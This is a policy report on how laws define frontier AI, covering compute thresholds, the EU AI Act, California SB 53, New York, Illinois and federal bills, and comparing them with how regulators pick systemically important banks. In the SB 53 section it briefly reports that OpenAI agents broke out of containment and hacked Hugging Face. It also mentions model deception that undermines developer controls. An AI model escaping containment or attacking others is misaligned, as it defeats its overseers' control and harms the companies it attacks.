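# How to define frontier AI in law: lessons from systemically important banks and export-control lists

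## What must a legal definition of frontier AI do?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. These models can write software, reason through scientific problems and operate other programs, and companies build them into many products. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on the developers of such models, including reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. Each law needs a definition that determines which models or companies these duties apply to.

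The everyday meaning of "frontier" is too loose for a legal definition. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) applied the word to whatever is state of the art and listed seven models that qualified in May 2026. Anthropic's model on the list was Claude Opus 4.7, but by December the company had released Opus 5.5. Developers cannot determine their obligations from a word that covers different models after every release. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the likely effects of this uncertainty. Some companies would follow rules that do not bind them, out of caution, while others would break rules they did not think applied to them. The result would be less protection for the public and more litigation.

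A law also cannot simply regulate "AI". In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) reviewed the definitions that computer scientists, lawyers and governments had proposed and found them vague and far too broad. Many of them cover programs that play games.

### Two kinds of mistake

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need the rule, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett bases the objection to over-inclusion on the principle of proportionality, which forbids EU law from going further than its purpose requires. Under-inclusion conflicts with effectiveness because the law then fails to achieve its purpose.

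Over-inclusion burdens firms that may lack the staff to comply, and it gives regulators reports about harmless models to read. Under-inclusion means that nobody has to test a dangerous model or report its failures. Firms can add up their compliance costs and lobby against them, but the harm from a model the law missed isn't apparent until it happens, so political pressure probably favours drawing the boundary too narrowly. The California Legislature openly accepted some under-inclusion in *California SB 53* (2025). It acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk, and it left that problem to later legislation.

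Any legal boundary will cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones, because danger varies by degrees and a legal boundary has only two sides. Lawmakers can still limit the damage. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose that crude measures should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government, and that heavier duties should wait for a more precise measure. Wrongly requiring a company to notify the government does much less harm than wrongly forbidding it to release a product.

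### What to define, and by what measure

A law can attach duties to a model, a system, a developer or a use. Heim and Koessler define a model as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its source code. They count everything beyond that, such as the interface customers use to reach the model, as part of the system. Products like OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, which let a model control a computer, are systems in this sense, and Sexton warns that rules for models will not cover them.

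A definition by developer specifies which companies are covered. The California Department of Technology, in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, describes a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A definition by use covers systems by the task they perform, such as facial recognition, one of Schuett's examples, regardless of who developed them.

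Whatever the law regulates, officials need something to measure. A threshold is a value that, once crossed, brings a model, firm or item under a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, compares the main options for frontier AI with familiar thresholds from other fields.

| Measure | What it might look like for AI | A similar rule elsewhere | When the number exists |
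|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 or 10^26 operations | US air-pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Capability | A high score at finding software vulnerabilities | A US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Money | Developer revenue above $500 million | US record-keeping duties that start at $500,000 of annual revenue | Once the year's accounts close |
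| Reach or function | Number of business users, or use in hiring | EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting from the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, revenue or headcount is a sensible measure. If they fear that criminals will misuse a model, test results are more relevant, and if they fear disruption from wide adoption, they should look at reach. Most AI laws nevertheless use training compute, largely for practical reasons.

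### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires, such as "do not exceed 75 miles per hour", before people act, while a court or an official decides afterwards what a standard, such as "drive safely", required in the circumstances.

Montana once tried to regulate speed by a standard alone. State law told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles, at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry and nearly empty road, and gave him a ticket. Two juries convicted him. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held the speed provision void for vagueness, because an ordinary driver could not tell from it what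 conduct was criminal. The officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable, and the state's Attorney General could not give the judges a number when they asked. Enforcement depended on the individual judgement of some 190 officers. Montana then adopted a limit of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, as Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

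A numerical speed limit has faults too, because it prohibits driving an excellent car at 80 on an empty interstate but allows driving at 70 in fog. States therefore keep standards as well. The Montana Supreme Court pointed out that prosecutors could still charge dangerous drivers under the reckless and careless driving statutes.

For AI, "more than 10^26 operations" is a rule and "a model that poses a serious risk to public safety" is a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches to regulating frontier developers. Specific rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends that regulators start mostly with principles and become more specific as they learn.

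Their recommendation, though, concerns what developers must do, not who counts as a developer under the law. It assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for a large company that knows the law covers it, but much less plausible for a firm of thirty people trying to work out whether it is covered at all. Lawmakers can use a rule to determine which developers are covered and still write those developers' duties as standards.

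### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The total is easy to confuse with speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

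For the language models behind chatbots, the usual estimate needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

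Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Ten thousand A100s would need about 20 weeks for this training run at full rated speed, and longer in practice. The computation used is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but well under half of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. The same model therefore exceeds the threshold in the EU but not in either state.

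The arithmetic is rough, but Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little when the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. It is harder to decide which operations to count. The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The preamble to the EU AI Act would also count the later stages, in which developers refine the model. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total when they wrote. That argument is weaker now because much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers.

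### Why proxies weaken

Lawmakers count computing operations because compute is a measurable proxy for the danger they want to control. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to go with lower loss (the model's error in predicting text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. Two equally capable models can also pose different levels of danger, depending on who has access to them and how well society can defend itself.

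*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute a proxy for a proxy and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a measure has no consequences for companies, it moves with what it stands for because the same causes drive both. Once it brings burdens, companies have a reason to change it without changing what it stands for.

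In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers pace themselves by common limits on pre-training loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, a direct competitor, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability, because loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

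Developers could also alter their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good, and they would lose almost nothing by doing so. A cap on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier, and they would still be complying with the limit.

A rule based on compute is harder to evade deliberately. Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same algorithms, a developer that cuts its training compute to avoid regulation gets a weaker model. But better algorithms deliver the same ability with fewer operations, so a model can escape the rule even if no one meant to evade it. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read this as bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute.

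### Five tests for a definition

Schuett's requirements come from EU and US law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Heim and Koessler add practical requirements. Together, these give five tests for any definition, whatever it measures.

*Fit with risk* combines the two errors described above: the definition should catch the dangerous cases and leave the rest alone.

*Knowability in advance* matters because a duty is useless if the developer learns of it too late. A company budgets its compute before training, but it learns what the model can do only after training, and how many people use it only after release. A duty to guard the model against theft during training therefore cannot depend on a test score from the finished model.

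*Verifiability by outsiders* means that someone other than the developer can check whether the definition applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and very few concluded that they were. Cloud providers can observe how much compute a customer uses without seeing its data or designs, but outsiders may be unable to tell how large a training dataset is.

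*Resistance to gaming* depends on what a developer must give up to get under the threshold. With a training-compute threshold, the developer usually gives up some capability. But a developer may be able to get under a benchmark threshold without giving up anything, by deliberately lowering one score on a model that remains just as strong.

A definition lacks *durability* if it comes to cover too few models or too many. Better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute than a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets let more and more developers exceed it. Sexton cites projections that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, when that threshold would no longer single out a select few.

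These tests conflict. Estimates of risk and measurements of capability match the danger most closely, but they are also the hardest to obtain early or to agree on. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then use evaluations of the model to decide what further measures it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is less favourable towards compute, but recommends the same role for it if lawmakers use it at all.

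Regulators have already met these conflicts in two other fields. Financial authorities single out institutions whose failure would damage everyone else, and US law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision. Export-control officials define dangerous goods by technical parameters. In the 1990s the United States defined a supercomputer by its millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure similar to today's compute thresholds, and ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the limit. Finance thus offers experience with defining firms, and export control with defining items. Neither field matches AI exactly, because banks publish audited accounts and supercomputers must be physically shipped across borders, while anyone who holds a model's weights can send a copy over the internet.

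## Which AI systems do current laws and bills count as frontier?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws for the most capable general-purpose models, while Congress had several proposals but no statute. All four laws use training compute in their definitions, but they differ on the compute threshold, whether the developer's size matters, and whether officials may add models below the threshold.

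### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The number 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions for reporting, as the order required. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

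No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the executive order, so the threshold left existing models alone and applied to the next generation. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass it was Grok 3, in February 2025, after the order had been revoked. The think tank also argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis, which is fair if it means that nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^26.

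When negotiators settled the EU's AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU therefore set its threshold just below the frontier of 2023, while the United States set its own, ten times higher, just above it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the compute behind notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, so the gap between the two thresholds is only about a year and a half of growth.

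The American threshold of 10^26 was meant to last only until officials found a better one, but it remained in use after the order ended and is now the main American definition of frontier AI. State Senator Scott Wiener used it in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Biden administration used it again to identify "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Three states have since written it into law.

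### The EU AI Act

The lower of the Act's two categories is the general-purpose AI model. Article 3 defines it as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

"Significant generality" is a standard that developers could dispute at length, so the Commission added an indicative criterion in guidelines it published in July 2025. Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the category even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job.

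The upper category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", which here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, not financial risk. A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition sets no numerical threshold, and the bar rises as the most advanced models improve. Training compute serves only as evidence of these capabilities. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

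Article 52 lets the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the Center for Data Innovation's summary, that means showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the upper category.

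The largest Llama 3.1 model was among the strongest models when Meta released it in 2024 but is far behind now. The presumption still applies because the model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Its provider would have a good argument that it no longer meets the definition, since it no longer matches the most advanced models. But the provider has to make that argument, because the presumption does not expire on its own.

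The Commission can also move a model into the upper category when it is below 10^25. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
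- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, treats the Commission's power to designate models below the 10^25 threshold as one of the main differences between the EU's rules and the American bills. This power lets the EU cover a small, efficient and dangerous model, but it also means that a provider below the threshold cannot be certain its model will not be designated. The Commission may also change the thresholds themselves.

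### California

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model with the intention of using that much compute, so a company can enter the category before it knows what its model can do. The law contains no designation power and no rebuttable presumption.

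Revenue comes last. The $500 million threshold separates "large" frontier developers from the rest, and the heavier duties depend on it.

Frontier developers of any size must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

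Earlier drafts of the bill covered more companies and models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). To meet opposition, the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with a yearly report that makes recommendations. The higher revenue threshold alone exempts a company earning $200 million from owing the state a safety framework.

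A company that meets every part of this definition may still have nothing to report after an alarming event, because the statute also limits which incidents must be reported. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is hurt. Deception by the model is reportable without any injury, but only if it undermines the developer's own controls and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

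In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Lowering the law's compute threshold would not fix a definition of harm that is too narrow.

California may soon rely less on the frontier category. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53's definitions stand until the legislature changes them.

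### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Under the original definition, a model counted as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, could also count. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives the cost threshold for these smaller models as $5 million.

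Amendments to New York's act in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Without the distillation clause, the act can miss a strong model that a developer trained cheaply from a stronger one. Removing the cost floor has the opposite effect, because the act will keep covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations after cheaper chips bring their cost below $100 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

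Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. A company that has worked out whether it is a large frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois has therefore very nearly worked it out for all three. The states differ in the duties they impose. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois requires independent audits, which California and New York dropped from their bills.

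Michigan's House Bill 4668 is an exception because it has no compute threshold. The Reason Foundation reports that its test is based only on spending. The bill would cover a developer that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. In mid-2026, CSIS described the bill as not close to final approval.

### The federal proposals

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which used the 10^26 definition. *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the draft would also pre-empt certain state AI laws, so a definition in the final statute could replace the states' definitions.

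Part of that project became a bill on 23 July, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule, and duties that rise with the developer's size. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

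Executive branch officials have picked out individual models without waiting for a definition of frontier AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect kept Anthropic from freely releasing its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. CSIS reports that a directive of 12 June barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This approach covers the right models if officials choose well, but a developer can't know beforehand whether its next model will be on the list.

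### Should the US threshold move to 10^25?

The largest dispute over the American number began with a company that the rules would bind. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation with a threshold ten times lower than the states'. A developer would fall under it only by meeting two conditions together:

1. It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training.
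2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The alternative spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little or no revenue, which California's revenue test would treat as a smaller developer. The framework also treats the theft of a covered model's weights as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. Anthropic thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability test may then make more sense.

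In October Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies". Safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the bill would cover far too many companies. In a post on 17 October, he predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

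EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks argued again on 30 November that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. Rules meant for the frontier would then also apply to developers of much weaker systems. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so well-funded laboratories could absorb them while smaller rivals struggled.

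The comparison with 10^27 is open to doubt because, as backslashN noted on LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations. If some of those models were at the frontier, and if SB 53 counts operations as Anthropic does, then 10^26 is too high to describe the frontier, because some of the most capable models in the world do not count as frontier models in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its other models would not need the report that California requires with each new release of a frontier model.

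The second condition determines whether start-ups would suffer. Sacks would be right about a bill that used compute alone, since Kumar and Manning estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and small companies would surely have trained some of them. His objection mostly fails against the June framework, which does not cover a company with neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a research budget above $1 billion, however much compute it uses. Sacks did say "eventually", and successful start-ups do grow, but a company with $500 million in revenue is no longer the kind of small firm the objection is meant to protect. If its models pass 10^26 FLOP, it also becomes a large developer under California law.

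With the money condition in place, the lower threshold would mainly affect the big companies, which would have to test and report on more of their models, including the smaller and cheaper ones. That would also be a burden, though a different one from the one Sacks describes.

### One developer under each definition

Larch is an invented company that earned $200 million last year, all of it from AI. It has trained a general-purpose chatbot model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it sells access to the model in Europe and the United States.

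| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Result for Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper category | In force | Capabilities matching the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumed covered, may rebut |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Not covered |
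| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced by amendment | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million compute cost, or certain distilled models | Money spent on compute | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Not covered |
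| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | Duties rise with size | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Company proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Not covered, unless research spending exceeds $1 billion |

In the EU, Larch must notify the Commission because its compute is five times the threshold, and its modest revenue makes no difference. Its best hope is to submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models, which may well be true of a model this size in late 2026. In the three states, its compute is half the threshold, so the model does not count as frontier whatever Larch's revenue.

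Suppose Larch spends another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the same model. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, and because California counts this later training, Larch becomes a frontier developer there. It must publish the short report when it releases the improved model and report any critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If its revenue then rises to $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Anthropic's framework would also cover Larch once its revenue passed $500 million, with or without the extra training. In the EU, the presumption applied from the start, and the improvement only makes it harder to rebut.

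## How do financial regulators decide which institutions are systemically important?

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated much like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September the fund announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors expected to get back. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and those funds cut their lending to ordinary companies that relied on them for short-term cash. Also on 16 September, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG rather than risk a second failure.

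The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, says in *Global systemically important banks* that such firms need special rules because a bank pursuing its own profit does not take into account the losses its failure would cause elsewhere. It may therefore take more risk than is good for the system. If its lenders also expect a government rescue, they have less reason to watch it closely, and failure becomes more likely.

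To decide which firms face extra rules, international regulators score the largest banks, the US Congress has set an asset threshold for American banks, and a council of US officials judges other financial companies one at a time.

### The score for global banks

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank that must hold extra capital because it is on an international list. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, publishes the list each November and uses the Basel Committee's method to choose the banks.

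The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. Regulators deliberately leave out how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. An AI law built on this principle would count a very capable model as frontier no matter how carefully its developer had tested it.

Five categories each make up 20 percent of the score:

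- *Size* matters because other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business.
- *Cross-border activity* matters because authorities in several countries have to coordinate when the bank fails.
- *Interconnectedness* covers the loans and other contracts through which one firm's distress reaches the next.
- *Substitutability* covers services, such as payments, that customers would struggle to get elsewhere.
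- *Complexity* adds to the time and cost of winding a bank down.

Thirteen indicators measure the categories. For each one, the calculation compares the bank with a sample of the world's main banks:

indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the sample's total) × 10,000

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add.

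Alder is an invented bank with the following shares of the sample totals.

| Category | Alder's share of each total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 1.5% | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 2.0%, liabilities 1.6% | 180 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 1.5%, debts to them 1.2%, securities issued 1.8% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients 0.6%, payments 1.2%, underwriting 0.9%, trading volume 0.9% | 90 |
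| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives 0.9%, hard-to-value assets 1.5%, securities for trading or sale 1.2% | 120 |

Most category scores are simple averages. In the substitutability category, assets held for clients and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading volume, which gives (2 × 60 + 2 × 120 + 90 + 90) ÷ 6 = 90. The overall score is the average of the five categories:

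(150 + 180 + 150 + 90 + 120) ÷ 5 = 138

The cutoff is 130, so Alder is a G-SIB. Its size alone would not have determined this. A bank with 1.5 percent of the total in every category would score 150, but a bank of the same size with almost no foreign business or derivatives would score well below 130.

In 2013 the Basel Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points, after finding that it was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities more than intended. A bank that scored 1,000 for substitutability would otherwise get 200 points towards its overall score, enough to make it a G-SIB even if it scored zero in every other category. Under the cap it gets 100 and needs another 30 from the other categories to qualify.

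### Judgement, surcharges and the 2026 list

Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or moving a bank to a different level. The Basel Committee expects this to be rare and requires documented evidence that others can check. Supervisors' arguments must concern the effect of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification for lowering the bank's capital requirement than for raising it, while foreign authorities need a stronger justification for raising it. The Basel Committee then makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decisions in consultation with it.

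The overall score also determines how much extra capital a bank needs. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the web page with the data behind the scores, sets out five "buckets", each 100 points wide. Each bucket has a surcharge, set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans for more than safe government bonds. The bank must meet the surcharge with common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and takes losses first. Alder is in the lowest bucket, where the surcharge is 1%, so if it has €600 billion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €6 billion in common equity.

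The FSB released its latest list on 25 November 2026. It contains the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Most of the names below come from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), by Yicai Global's Chinese-language sister outlet, 第一财经.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
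| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

JPMorgan Chase can see from the empty top bucket what surcharge it would face if it grew enough to move up. If a bank outgrows the existing buckets, the Basel Committee will add more, with higher surcharges.

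Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas moved up, so its surcharge will rise to 2 percent, while Mitsubishi UFJ's will fall to 1 percent. Under the schedule in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), higher requirements apply from the January fourteen months after each November list, so BNP Paribas's increase will take effect in January 2028. A lower requirement applies immediately unless national authorities delay it.

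Besides holding extra capital, G-SIBs must have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb losses in a failure, plan for their own orderly closure, and meet stricter expectations for risk management and data. The FSB based its 2025 list mostly on figures from the end of 2024, so a bank's capital requirement reflects its business about two years earlier. Frontier AI models would change far more in that time than large banks usually do.

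Outsiders can check nearly all of the arithmetic. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their thirteen indicators, and the Basel Committee publishes the sample totals and the cutoff. No AI law gives the public comparable information about training compute.

### When every bank grows

Alder's score depends on its share of the sample totals, so it stays at 138 if every bank in the sample doubles in size. Alder can drop off the list even while growing. If all its amounts rise by 10 percent while the sample totals rise by 25 percent, its score falls to 138 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25, or about 121, and it is no longer a G-SIB unless supervisors intervene.

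Total exposures in the Basel Committee's sample of banks rose from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. A bank with €1,000 billion in total exposures would therefore have scored about 151 for size against the first total but 89 against the second. Part of the increase in the total comes from a rule change, because the committee later began to count banks' insurance subsidiaries.

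The United States also uses a second score, which works differently. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American surcharges, calls the share-based score method 1 and the second score method 2. An American bank that reaches 130 under method 1 is a G-SIB and must then calculate its method 2 score. Each score produces a surcharge, and the larger one applies.

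Method 2 replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which can disappear within days in a panic. For the other four categories, it multiplies the bank's own amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015 and based on global totals from the end of 2012 and 2013. Because the coefficients are fixed, a bank's score depends only on its own figures, which lets the bank plan. Under method 1, a bank that shrinks its business can still see its score rise if other banks shrink faster.

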